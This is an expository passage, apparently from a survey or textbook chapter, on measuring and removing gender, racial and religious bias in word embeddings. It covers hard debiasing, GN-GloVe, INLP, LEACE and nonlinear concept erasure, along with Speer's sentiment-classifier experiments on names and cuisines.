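Dev and Phillips recommend projecting every word, including "king" and "queen", without the lists or the equalizing. In their test, this left the WS score at 0.627, close to the original. They also ranked occupations by closeness to a set of male words and, separately, to a set of female words. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.798 in the original embedding, 0.917 after hard debiasing and 0.996 after projecting everything. The last figure is expected because removing gender from "he" and "she" gives them nearly the same vector. That may be acceptable in a program that never has to tell them apart, but it loses the distinction that hard debiasing was designed to keep.

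### Confining gender to one coordinate

Zhao and colleagues object that hard debiasing depends on a classifier whose mistakes carry over into the vectors, and deletes information that medicine or social science may need. Their gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe) instead reserves the last coordinate of each vector for gender during training, so a user can keep or drop it.

Training minimises GloVe's usual error plus two penalties. The first pushes words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition apart on the gender coordinate, for example towards 1 and −1. The second uses the remaining coordinates and penalises neutral words for any component along a gender direction. The program calculates this direction at the start of each pass through the data by averaging the differences between male words and their female counterparts. The method relies on WordNet definitions, rather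 than a separate classifier, to sort the vocabulary.

GN-GloVe reduced direct bias less than hard debiasing did. The average projection of occupations on the he–she direction was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. But GN-GloVe was better at telling definitions from stereotypes. Given four pairs, such as waiter–waitress, doctor–nurse, dog–cat and cup–lid, it picked the definitional pair (here waiter–waitress) as the best match for he–she 97.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for GloVe and 84.1% after hard debiasing.

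Training had already used most of those definitional pairs. On 40 questions built from two pairs it had not used, GN-GloVe scored 75%, GloVe 57.5% and hard debiasing 25%. Two pairs are very little evidence, but one would expect this order if hard debiasing had wrongly neutralized some of these words. GN-GloVe's accuracy on ordinary analogies fell from 70.8% to 68.9%, but its scores rose on most of the similarity tests.

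Zhao and colleagues also tested the embeddings in a system that decides which person a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" is the CEO, which fits the stereotype. Replacing "he" with "she" makes the sentence go against the stereotype. With GloVe vectors, the system scored 30.2 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others. The gap narrowed to 20.5 points with GN-GloVe, 16.1 with GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate, and 15.7 with hard debiasing.

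### Race and religion

Hard debiasing needs pairs of opposite words, which religions do not form. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, replaced the pairs with larger sets, such as judaism, christianity and islam, or rabbi, priest and imam. Their program subtracts each set's mean from its word vectors, and the remaining steps are the same as for pairs.

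With three groups, such as three religions, B needs at least two dimensions. On a single line, equalizing can put a word at only two points, so at least two of the three religions would get the same vector. The directions are also harder to interpret, because no axis runs from one group to its opposite.

The team trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences written by American Reddit users. To measure bias, they averaged the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between words for the groups and words for stereotypes about them, such as "greedy" and "terrorist". They called this score MAC and treated 1, the distance between unrelated words, as ideal.

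| MAC | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six changes are statistically significant. Programs that label names and phrases did slightly better with the debiased vectors, and programs that label parts of speech usually did slightly worse. Manzini and colleagues doubt that many of these performance differences are significant.

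MAC is a weak measure of unequal treatment because it does not compare the groups with each other, as *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) notes. Suppose "greedy" has a distance of 0.8 from one religion and 0.9 from another. If debiasing increases these distances to 0.9 and 1.0, MAC rises from 0.85 to 0.95, but the difference between the religions is still 0.1.

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) examined debiasing in the Reddit vectors, separating each group's own stereotypes from those about other groups and adding control words such as "hamburger". For most of the religious words, debiasing moved the stereotype and control words further away but barely changed the differences, and "muslim" was no better off relative to the others. For "christian" and "jew", the order reversed. The original MAC score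 of 0.859 was also less alarming than it looked. It corresponds to an average cosine of 0.14, and 44% of the neutral control words had cosines further from zero than that. So the method changes the vectors, but the MAC scores are poor evidence that it makes them fairer to any particular group.

Dev and Phillips avoid matched sets by using first names. They subtract the average vector of one group's names from that of the other, then remove the component along the resulting direction from every word vector. They use half of the names to find the direction and the other half to test the result. The WEAT effect size for European American and African American names with positive and negative words fell from 1.80 to 0.43. For names typical of young and old people, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.70. The reduction for African American names is better evidence of reduced bias than a change in MAC, because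 the WEAT compares the groups directly and the test names were not used to find the direction.

### The same projection in newer models

Projection is still used. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for fairness in language software, applies it to a language model's sentence vectors, usually with one bias direction. Later methods such as RLACE and LEACE aim to make gender undetectable by any linear classifier while changing the vectors as little as possible. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) warns that removing gender information can make a program worse at predicting professions, because many professions are strongly associated with gender. It proposes a projection that preserves the statistical link between the vectors and the task.

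The usual way to find a direction in a large language model is to subtract the model's average internal state for one group of inputs from its average for another. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) uses such directions to reduce race and gender bias in hiring tests. The paper first found that realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, could bring back bias of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair.

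## Does debiasing remove the bias or only hide it?

Hard debiasing does not control the distance between two neutral words, such as "nurse" and "receptionist". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that the bias survives in these distances. They agree that a word's position on the gender direction is a good indicator of its stereotype, but deny that the position is the stereotype itself. "Nurse" is also close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and it stays close to them after debiasing. A program that learns something about one of these words will tend to apply it to the others.

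### Why the neighbours stay

The earlier invented vector for nurse was (0.4, 0.917, 0), with gender as the first axis. We can add receptionist = (0.4, 0.8, 0.447). Both vectors have length one, and their cosine is 0.893. Neutralizing deletes the first coordinate and rescales the rest to length one, which gives nurse = (0, 1, 0) and receptionist = (0, 0.873, 0.488). Their cosine is now 0.873, almost as high as before, because most of their similarity came from the second axis.

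Real words usually change even less. If two words have a cosine of c with each other and cosines of a and b with the gender direction, neutralizing turns c into

(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Debiasing lowers the cosine between two occupations from 0.5 to 0.497 if both lean female by 0.08, the average lean in the Google News embedding.

Gender accounts for only 2% of the similarity between the invented vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist", according to β, the 2016 measure of indirect bias. The dispute is about the other 98%, which may reflect what the two jobs have in common or may include associations with women that lie along other axes. We can't tell which from the vectors alone.

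### Four tests on two embeddings

Gonen and Goldberg tested the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe, in which Zhao and colleagues had confined gender to one coordinate. They dropped words that are gendered by definition and labelled the others male or female by their projection on the he–she direction before debiasing. All four tests measure how much of this original gender association remains after debiasing.

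For the clustering test, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and split them into two groups with k-means, a program that groups nearby vectors without using labels. They then counted how many words landed in the group that matched their gender bias before debiasing. Random grouping would match about 50%.

The neighbour test counts how many of a word's nearest neighbours were male-biased before debiasing and correlates that number with the word's original projection. The classifier test uses a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries. It is trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and then predicts the former gender of the other 4,000.

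| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe, ordinary | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The fourth test repeats the WEAT's three gender comparisons with first names instead of words such as "he" and "sister", which the debiasing methods already handle well. Male names were still significantly associated with careers, mathematics and science in both embeddings. The weakest result was for science in the hard-debiased vectors (p = 0.047).

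Gonen and Goldberg report no effect sizes for this test and no figures for the original embeddings. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports both for word2vec. Hard debiasing nearly halved the effect size for science, from 1.57 to 0.83, but lowered it only from 1.82 to 1.57 for mathematics and from 1.89 to 1.80 for careers.

Some of the words' former gender association remains after debiasing in all of these tests, but the measured amount depends on the set-up. When Wang's team ran the clustering test on hard-debiased word2vec vectors, they got 74.3% instead of 92.5%. They got only 62.1% on hard-debiased GloVe vectors, and 100% on GN-GloVe, which is worse than the 85.6% in the table.

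### Stereotype or ordinary meaning?

Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge in a footnote that Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described indirect bias in 2016. They object that the 2016 paper treats indirect bias mostly as a nuance, does not measure how widespread it is before and after debiasing, and offers no method to counter it.

The 2016 paper also contains a stronger reply, which is that words such as "mathematician" and "geometry" would be neighbours even without stereotypes. The clustering test has the same problem. Its male words include "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and its female words include "bra", "diets" and "sew". K-means would probably separate sports vocabulary from clothing vocabulary even if neither had any connection with gender. "Bra", "mums" and "breastfeeding" are also hardly stereotypes, although the filter for gendered words didn't remove them.

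Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted such groups to survive. Their stated aims include keeping fashion words together and football words together. A method could reach a neighbour correlation of zero only by breaking up these groups, which would remove much of what makes an embedding useful.

As a control, Gonen and Goldberg could have taken the most extreme words along a direction with no social meaning, such as ice–steam, deleted that direction and run the same clustering. If those words also stayed in their groups, the 92.5% would reflect how little deleting one direction changes a 300-dimensional space, not something specific to gender.

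This reply weakens the claim that the debiased embedding is itself still prejudiced, but it does much less to address Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry about programs that learn from past decisions. They call stereotyped analogies "party tricks" and expect discrimination to arise in another way. A classifier trained on biased hiring records could learn to favour men from words that correlate with being a man, without using "he" or "she". This could happen even if "softball" is close to "pitcher" for good reasons.

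### Double-hard debiasing

Wang and colleagues thought hard debiasing fails partly because word frequency distorts the gender direction. To test this, they doubled the number of sentences containing "boy" in a corpus and retrained GloVe. The length of the boy–girl difference vector changed by 5.8%, while the length of the man–woman vector changed by only 1.8%.

Double-hard debiasing deletes another direction before it runs hard debiasing. To choose that direction, the program computes the principal components of the 500 most male and 500 most female words. It deletes one component at a time, applies hard debiasing and runs the clustering test. It then takes the component whose removal gave the lowest clustering accuracy and deletes it from the whole vocabulary. This was the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

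Going from hard to double-hard debiasing lowered clustering accuracy from 62.1% to 55.5% in GloVe and from 74.3% to 52.3% in word2vec. But the program had chosen which component to delete by its score on this same test, using the same words. The WEAT is a more independent test, and there the extra deletion had almost no effect in GloVe. The effect size for careers was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after double-hard debiasing.

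The algorithm also does not check that the deleted component is related to frequency. The component might just as well be the direction that separates sports from fashion. The method does not guarantee any limit on what a classifier can still recover.

### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses classifiers to find the directions. A linear classifier multiplies each of a vector's coordinates by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. The weights form a direction, w, and if each word vector's component along w is deleted, the classifier gives every word the same score. The vectors that score zero make up the classifier's nullspace, which is why the method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

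Deleting one direction is rarely enough. If "surgeon" and "captain" have low values on the second axis of the invented example, where "nurse" and "receptionist" have high ones, a new classifier can still tell the pairs apart after the first axis is gone. INLP trains that classifier, deletes its direction too, and continues until no new linear classifier does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues then call gender linearly guarded. Each deletion can also remove useful information. In the three-dimensional example, deleting the second axis would leave "nurse" with only zeros. Losing a few dozen dimensions does less damage to vectors that have 300.

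The team ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, using the 7,500 most male words, the 7,500 most female words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions to remove, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing the differences between the words in the ten hand-picked pairs from 2016 lowered it only to 80.7%.

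The clusters disappeared as well, and none of the three WEAT comparisons with names remained significant. The clustering result follows partly from the debiasing method, because k-means with two groups divides the space along a flat boundary, as a linear classifier does. The vectors stayed useful, and their agreement with human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

But a small neural network, which can combine coordinates non-linearly, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Professions also kept many of their gendered neighbours, with the neighbour correlation falling only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that some of this may reflect ordinary meaning, since "chemist" will count as male as long as it is close to other sciences that used to lean male.

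Later work questioned whether the many rounds were necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes only the direction from the average male vector to the average female one. This prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP did better on the WEAT, but most of that improvement came after linear classifiers could already no longer recover gender. The paper therefore concludes that the extra rounds are unlikely to remove subtler forms of bias.

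### LEACE and equal averages

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing if and only if all groups have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score for women equals its score for the average of the women's vectors, so if women and men have the same average vector, they also get the same average score. With the convex penalties that programs normally use in training, varying the scores around that average cannot lower the expected penalty, so no linear classifier can do better than one that gives everyone the same score.

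Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It replaces each vector x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors, and W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part along the difference between the groups' averages, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result. For two groups, this removes one dimension. The difference between LEACE and INLP is largest for grammar. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still did not erase them completely.

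The guarantee is narrow. If women have the values −3 and 3 on some axis and men have −1 and 1, both groups average zero, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way can't use the axis to tell them apart. A program that uses the distance from zero classifies all four correctly. Even a simple cut-off at 2 gets three of the four right, which the theorem allows because it concerns the average penalty, not every possible cut-off.

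The *LEACE* paper conjectures that nobody can stop every non-linear classifier from detecting a concept such as gender without ruining the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain gender in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to decrypt it before removing it.

### Gender within a profession

The same paper tests LEACE on BERT's vectors for short online biographies, which a linear classifier uses to predict each person's profession. It measures bias as the difference between how often the classifier recognises women's and men's professions correctly. The root mean square of this difference across professions fell from 0.198 before erasure to 0.084 afterwards. But when the classifier was trained afresh on the erased vectors, it rose again to 0.158, even though gender was linearly guarded.

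Ravfogel and colleagues had noted in 2020 that guarding holds on average over a whole dataset, so gender may still be recoverable among nurses alone, for example. They therefore trained each of their classifiers on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, have since proved that the two kinds of guarding conflict. Suppose there are only nurses and surgeons, and that within each profession women and men have the same average vector, m₁ for nurses and m₀ for surgeons. If nurses make up a share p of the women and q of the men, the overall averages for women and men differ by

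(p − q)(m₁ − m₀)

If a larger share of women than men are nurses in a dataset of nurses and surgeons, a developer can hide gender from linear classifiers overall or within each profession, but can't do both and still predict the profession. Doing both would require nurses and surgeons to have the same average vector, and then no linear classifier could tell the professions apart.

An invented example shows the conflict. Nurses average 1 on some axis and surgeons average 0, regardless of sex. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons, women average 0.8 and men 0.2. One way to equalise these averages is to subtract 0.6 from every woman's score. Both sexes then average 0.2, but female nurses average 0.4 and male nurses still average 1. A program that uses this axis to find nurses would rank male nurses above female nurses.

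He and colleagues tested the idea on image embeddings rather than text. Across four models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, the attribute LEACE had erased remained detectable among pictures with the same task label. They then adapted LEACE to equalise the averages within each label, which restored most of the accuracy lost with the standard version. The proof holds for vectors of any kind. It also applies to the projection in the 2025 paper *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, which keeps the link between vectors and task. Where gender and profession are associated, that method must leave gender detectable within professions.

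### Erasing what non-linear classifiers can find

An older approach trains two models together. One learns the word vectors, while the other, called an adversary, is trained to predict each word's gender projection from its vector. The vectors are adjusted to make those predictions fail. Gonen and Goldberg expected this method to be as superficial as hard debiasing, because it relies on the same gender direction, but they did not test it.

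Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, applied their tests to hard debiasing and adversarial debiasing. Hard debiasing lowered clustering accuracy from 99.4% to 88.9%, and adversarial debiasing lowered it to 66%. The neighbour correlation fell from 0.884 to 0.693 and 0.431 respectively. But the corpus was a single book, *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words. Kenna also reports no test of whether the vectors were still useful, which matters because a method that scrambled the vectors would also do well on both measures.

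*Shielded Representations* (2023) keeps the repeated projections of INLP but takes their directions from neural networks instead of linear classifiers. Such methods do not necessarily prevent a new network from recovering the erased information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trained new non-linear classifiers on vectors already treated with earlier erasure methods, including non-linear ones. The classifiers could still partly recover gender from the biographies, and within each profession the vectors of women and men remained distinguishable.

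The debiasing method Obliviator minimises a statistic called HSIC. With suitable settings, HSIC is zero only if two variables are completely independent, so it also detects non-linear relationships. Obliviator works in small steps, which lets researchers track how much accuracy at the main task is lost with each reduction in leakage. More capable language models lose less accuracy, and their vectors separate gender from other content more cleanly.

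Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report an even better trade-off on the biographies. Their encoder turns a vector x into an erased vector z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z and the person's gender. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and any dependence between z and gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, z can drop it and keep everything else. The team proved that if the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is fully independent of gender, no classifier of any kind can recover gender from z, and z preserves as much other information as possible.

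The proof assumes that everything else in x is independent of gender. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealised, and small violations did only slight damage in simulations. In a set of biographies where most nurses are women, the violation is not small, because profession is evidence of gender. Erasing gender completely would therefore also erase some information about profession. The guarantee also applies to an ideal result that real training may not reach.

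### Encoding gender and using it

All these tests check whether a program can recover gender from the vectors. But the remaining information affects people only if a downstream system uses it. A scorer that uses only the third coordinate of the invented vectors gives "nurse" 0 and "receptionist" 0.447, whatever the first two coordinates contain. *LEACE* notes that a system's output can depend on gender only if its input carries information about gender. However, the input can carry that information without affecting the output.

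Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by deleting it and measuring how the model's output changes. The *LEACE* paper erased part-of-speech information from BERT, one layer at a time. This had only a mild effect on BERT's word predictions up to layer 8 and the greatest effect in layer 11, although linear classifiers read parts of speech most easily from earlier layers. BERT therefore doesn't rely on this information most in the layers where it is easiest to recover.

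Wang and colleagues used the pronoun test from Zhao and colleagues to compare gender bias in several versions of GloVe. They reported the gap between stereotypical and other sentences separately for two sentence templates.

| GloVe vectors | Clustering accuracy | Career–family effect size | Pronoun gap, template 1 | Pronoun gap, template 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 1.81 | 29.0 | 15.2 |
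| GN-GloVe | 100% | 1.82 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.1% | 1.55 | 19.7 | 2.3 |
| Double-hard debiasing | 55.5% | 1.53 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

GN-GloVe reduced the pronoun gap by more than half on both templates, although neither clustering nor the WEAT showed any improvement. Superficial debiasing can thus change what a system does. The ranking of the methods is less certain. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller gap with hard debiasing than with GN-GloVe, but here the result depends on the template. Double-hard debiasing looks better in this test than in the WEAT, and its extra direction was chosen without using the pronoun sentences. On the first template, about half of its improvement came from doing worse on stereotypical sentences.

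The retrained profession classifier, however, is evidence that debiasing can hide bias without removing it. Its gap of 0.158 suggests that a system will use the information an eraser leaves behind if this helps it predict its training labels. Gonen and Goldberg feared this would happen in hiring, though they did not train a classifier on résumés.

Their central observation, that deleting a gender direction leaves gender recoverable, has held up, and the teams that build erasers now start from it. They in turn call hard debiasing a "perfect solution" to the narrower problem of removing that direction from neutral words. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend debiased embeddings as the default, to "err on the side of neutrality", while Gonen and Goldberg warn against trusting them to make a system gender-neutral. The 2026 proof counts against any such default. To hide gender among people with the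 same profession, an eraser needs data on their professions, and the publisher of a general-purpose embedding cannot know whether its users will predict professions, rate restaurants or do something else.

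## How did a word embedding mark down Mexican restaurants?

A sentiment classifier is a program that judges whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Companies use these programs to sort customer feedback and monitor social media. In July 2017, Robyn Speer of the software company Luminoso published the code for one in a tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. It appeared on the blog of ConceptNet, a database of knowledge about words that she worked on. She chose a typical method of the time at each step to show how easily a programmer could build a prejudiced system by accident.

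### Six tokens, one difference

Speer started with ready-made GloVe vectors for 1.9 million words, trained on web pages. Her examples of sentiment came from a published list of positive and negative words. From 90% of the list, she trained a logistic classifier, a linear classifier whose score for a word gives the odds that the word is positive:

score(w) = θ · w + b = log (P(positive) / P(negative))

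Here θ is the vector of weights and b is a constant. A score of 0 means the word is as likely to be positive as negative, and 2.2 means odds of nine to one that it is positive. The classifier correctly classified 95% of the words it had not seen in training. "Low-cost" scored 9.2, "sin" −7.8 and "fidget" −9.9.

The score of a sentence is the average of its words' scores:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
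| this example is pretty cool | 3.89 |
| this example is okay | 2.80 |
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| meh, this example sucks | −1.18 |

The program splits "let's" at the apostrophe, so each food sentence has six tokens, and only one differs between the Italian and Mexican sentences. That word accounts for the whole difference of 1.655 between the sentences' scores. Because a sentence's score is the average of its six tokens' scores, the scores for "italian" and "mexican" must differ by about 9.9, half the difference between "low-cost" and "fidget". The classifier's odds that "italian" is a positive word are about 20,000 times its odds for "mexican", though neither word expresses an opinion.

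This gap equals θ · (italian − mexican), so θ works much like the gender direction. It runs from negative to positive, and every word in the vocabulary has a position along it, even words unrelated to sentiment. The training list contains no neutral words, so training does not pull "mexican" towards zero. Speer also tried adding 800 neutral words as a third category, but the results hardly changed.

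### The restaurants

In the tutorial, which contains no restaurant reviews, Speer only remarks that the food sentences resemble an earlier experiment of hers, in which Mexican restaurants got "lower sentiment for no good reason". She had described that experiment in slightly more detail in April 2017, in *ConceptNet Numberbatch 17.04*, where she wrote that neither the star ratings nor the text of the reviews explained the low ranking. She blamed web pages about immigration, where "Mexican" often appears alongside "illegal". This makes the two words' vectors similar, and "illegal" would be a serious criticism of a restaurant. She published no reviews, scores or rankings from the experiment, so nobody can check the size of the effect or her explanation for it.

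The food sentences make the story plausible. In a 100-word review, replacing one "Italian" with "Mexican" would lower the average sentiment score by 0.1, much less than the 1.1 gap between "okay" and "pretty cool". But every review that mentions the cuisine would be marked down. Over hundreds of reviews, differences between generous and grumpy reviewers largely cancel out, but this penalty does not, so a Mexican restaurant could rank below an Italian one that customers like just as much.

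Reviewers may also write about Mexican restaurants differently. Luo, Gligorić and Jurafsky (2023), in *Othering and Low Status Framing of Immigrant Cuisines in US Restaurant Reviews*, analysed 2.1 million Yelp reviews of about 16,000 restaurants. Their program collected adjectives describing the food, staff or venue. For example, it counted "stinky" in "the restaurant was stinky", but not in "stinky tofu", the name of a Chinese dish. It matched the adjectives against word lists for luxury, cost, hygiene, exoticism and authenticity. They controlled for review length, the restaurant's price level and average star rating, and the neighbourhood's income and racial diversity.

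Reviews of Asian and Latin American restaurants used fewer words for luxury than reviews of European ones, and more words for cost and hygiene. Most of these differences persisted among expensive restaurants, but there only the Asian ones drew more hygiene words. Reviewers also called Asian and Latin American food exotic more often. They stressed authenticity more where fewer Asian or Hispanic people lived, which suggests that this way of writing comes mainly from people outside those groups. Yelp's data has no information about the reviewers, but Luo and colleagues found similar differences between cuisines within the work of 89 prolific reviewers.

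So the text of reviews does differ between cuisines, even for restaurants with the same star rating. Speer's remark that the text could not explain the ranking is therefore harder to accept without data. However, the words Luo's team counted would not necessarily lower a sentiment score. A reviewer who mentions hygiene implies that it was in doubt, but the hygiene word most typical of Latin American restaurants is "clean", a compliment. "Affordable" is also typical of them, and Speer's classifier gave the similar word "low-cost" a score of 9.2. A reviewer can therefore treat a restaurant as low-status in words that get a high score.

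A researcher could isolate the effect of the vectors by replacing "Mexican" with "Italian" in real reviews and scoring them again. This would take little effort, since Yelp's public dataset has 5.2 million restaurant reviews with star ratings. No known study does this or measures the effect on a platform's rankings. The closest is *Beyond the Star Rating* (2026), which uses large language models and text classifiers to extract opinions about six aspects of a restaurant from reviews. Food quality and service were the best predictors of ratings, and Italian and Chinese cuisines were more strongly associated with high ratings than American cuisine was. That result concerns customers' preferences and doesn't show whether the name of a cuisine changes a sentiment score.

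### Names from four groups

Speer's evidence on people's names is much better. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. Each sentence's score is the average of its four token scores, so the scores of the two names differ by 10.8, slightly more than those of "italian" and "mexican". She then scored 153 first names. The White and Black names came mostly from the 2017 WEAT study, and she added Hispanic names and Muslim names of Arabic or Urdu origin.

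She summarised the differences with the F-statistic, which divides the variation between the groups by the variation within them. If the groups did not differ, F would usually be close to 1. She repeated the procedure with the word2vec vectors from Google News and with ConceptNet Numberbatch, her own embedding, which includes a debiasing step adapted from Bolukbasi and colleagues.

| Vectors | Accuracy on sentiment words | F for names | p |
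|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 | 0.012 |

With GloVe, the group a name belongs to accounts for 21% of the variation in the names' scores. With Numberbatch, it accounts for about 7% (F = 3.8), if the embedding covers roughly the same number of names. The remaining difference is statistically significant, and Speer warns in the tutorial that the problem is smaller but not solved.

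The test has two weaknesses. Speer did not control for how often the names occur, and rare names can score as unpleasant just because they are rare. This could explain part of the low score for "Shaniqua", but hardly the one for "Mexican", which is a common word. Her program also converts all names to lower case, so it cannot distinguish Frank, Crystal and Ebony from the ordinary words "frank", "crystal" and "ebony", which adds noise to both the White and the Black list.

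### Was there really no trade-off?

When Speer switched from GloVe to Numberbatch, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 97.5% and the bias fell. She concluded that there is "no trade-off" between accuracy and fairness, and that data can be better because it is less racist.

The comparison does not support this, because the two embeddings differ in more than debiasing. Numberbatch joins several sets of vectors, including GloVe and word2vec, using the ConceptNet database, which contains facts about words that their neighbours in text do not reveal. ConceptNet's blog had reported better results than word2vec and GloVe before the April 2017 release introduced debiasing. The extra accuracy may therefore come entirely from the database.

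A fairer comparison would be between Numberbatch with and without debiasing. Speer made this comparison in her April post for tests of word similarity, where debiasing lowered the overall result by about 1%, less than the margin of error. That suggests debiasing does negligible harm to accuracy on these tests, but it gives no sign that removing prejudice improves accuracy. She did not publish the same comparison for the sentiment classifier.

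The drop in F is also to be expected from the way the embeddings were debiased. For gender, the debiasing step relies on crowd workers' judgements about which distinctions are appropriate. Speer had no such judgements for ethnicity and religion, so she removed the correlation between words for these groups and words for positive or negative sentiment. This is bound to reduce the differences between groups in a sentiment classifier's scores. The result is useful to anyone who builds such a classifier, but it is weak evidence about other associations, such as those between ethnicity and occupation.

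In a later post for Luminoso, Speer worried that the tutorial's conclusion had been too satisfying. She wrote that the term "de-biasing" somewhat overpromises, because prejudice can still enter a system at other stages even if the embedding is no longer an obvious source of it.

### Negative sentiment by nationality and religion

Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned the same idea into a general measure. They trained a logistic classifier on the word list that Speer had used, then had it predict how likely each of a set of nationality words, such as "Mexican" or "Scottish", was to be negative. They divided each probability by the total, so that the results pᵢ add up to one, and calculated how far these shares are from being equal:

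RNSB = Σ pᵢ log (t × pᵢ)

Here t is the number of words, and RNSB stands for relative negative sentiment bias. If all words have the same share, the score is zero. If three nationalities have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which already add up to one, the score is 0.20.

| RNSB | GloVe | word2vec | Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.623 | 0.195 | 0.010 |
| Religion | 0.369 | 0.103 | 0.029 |

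Sweeney and Najafian single out "Indian", "Mexican" and "Russian" as words that a system built on GloVe could treat with similar unfairness. This agrees with Speer's results for sentences about food, but the two findings are not fully independent because both used GloVe vectors and the same word list.

The worst embedding was different in the two tests. Speer found slightly larger differences in word2vec than in GloVe, but in Sweeney and Najafian's test, GloVe's score was more than three times as high as word2vec's. Speer tested first names, while Sweeney and Najafian tested nationalities and religions, so an engineer cannot assume an embedding that does well on one will do well on the other. Numberbatch did best in both tests. Speer credits the debiasing step, while Sweeney and Najafian credit the curated sources in its training data, and neither experiment can separate the two effects.

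RNSB also doesn't measure the overall level of negativity. If the three probabilities were 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the score would still be 0.20, although the classifier would rate all three words as clearly positive. Sweeney and Najafian argue that their measure is directly connected to discrimination because it uses a classifier's predictions instead of distances between vectors. However, the classifier scores isolated words, whereas a real system would score whole texts in which most words have nothing to do with nationality.

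### A name at the end of a film review

A Google team tested whole texts in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters* (Packer, Halpern and colleagues, 2018). They imagined a developer who has only 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews, so she uses a ready-made embedding to help her classifier handle words that are rare in her data. The team trained a linear classifier on the reviews with each of five embeddings. They added "reviewed by" and a first name to the end of each of the 100 shortest test reviews, and compared the average scores for African American and European American names, and for male and female names.

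The names changed the scores by amounts that varied with the embedding. As a control, Packer and colleagues trained another classifier on the same film reviews without an embedding. It did not show the same effect, so they concluded that the sentiment of the names came from the vectors and not from the reviews. This is the clearest evidence that an embedding can add its own bias. A classifier that uses an embedding learns from words like "brilliant" and "dull" which directions in the vector space are favourable, then uses those directions to score a name that may not occur in any of its training reviews.

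The experiment probably shows the effect near its strongest, because a name has more influence on a short text than on a long one. Packer and colleagues point out that the harm depends on the use. A small shift hardly matters to someone choosing a film, but it would matter if a studio paid actors according to their average review score. They suggest replacing all names with a single placeholder before scoring. Speer suggests having a person review the inferred scores and set those of names and ethnic groups to zero. Both fixes work with existing vectors, but they cover only the words that somebody thought to include.

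### 219 sentiment systems

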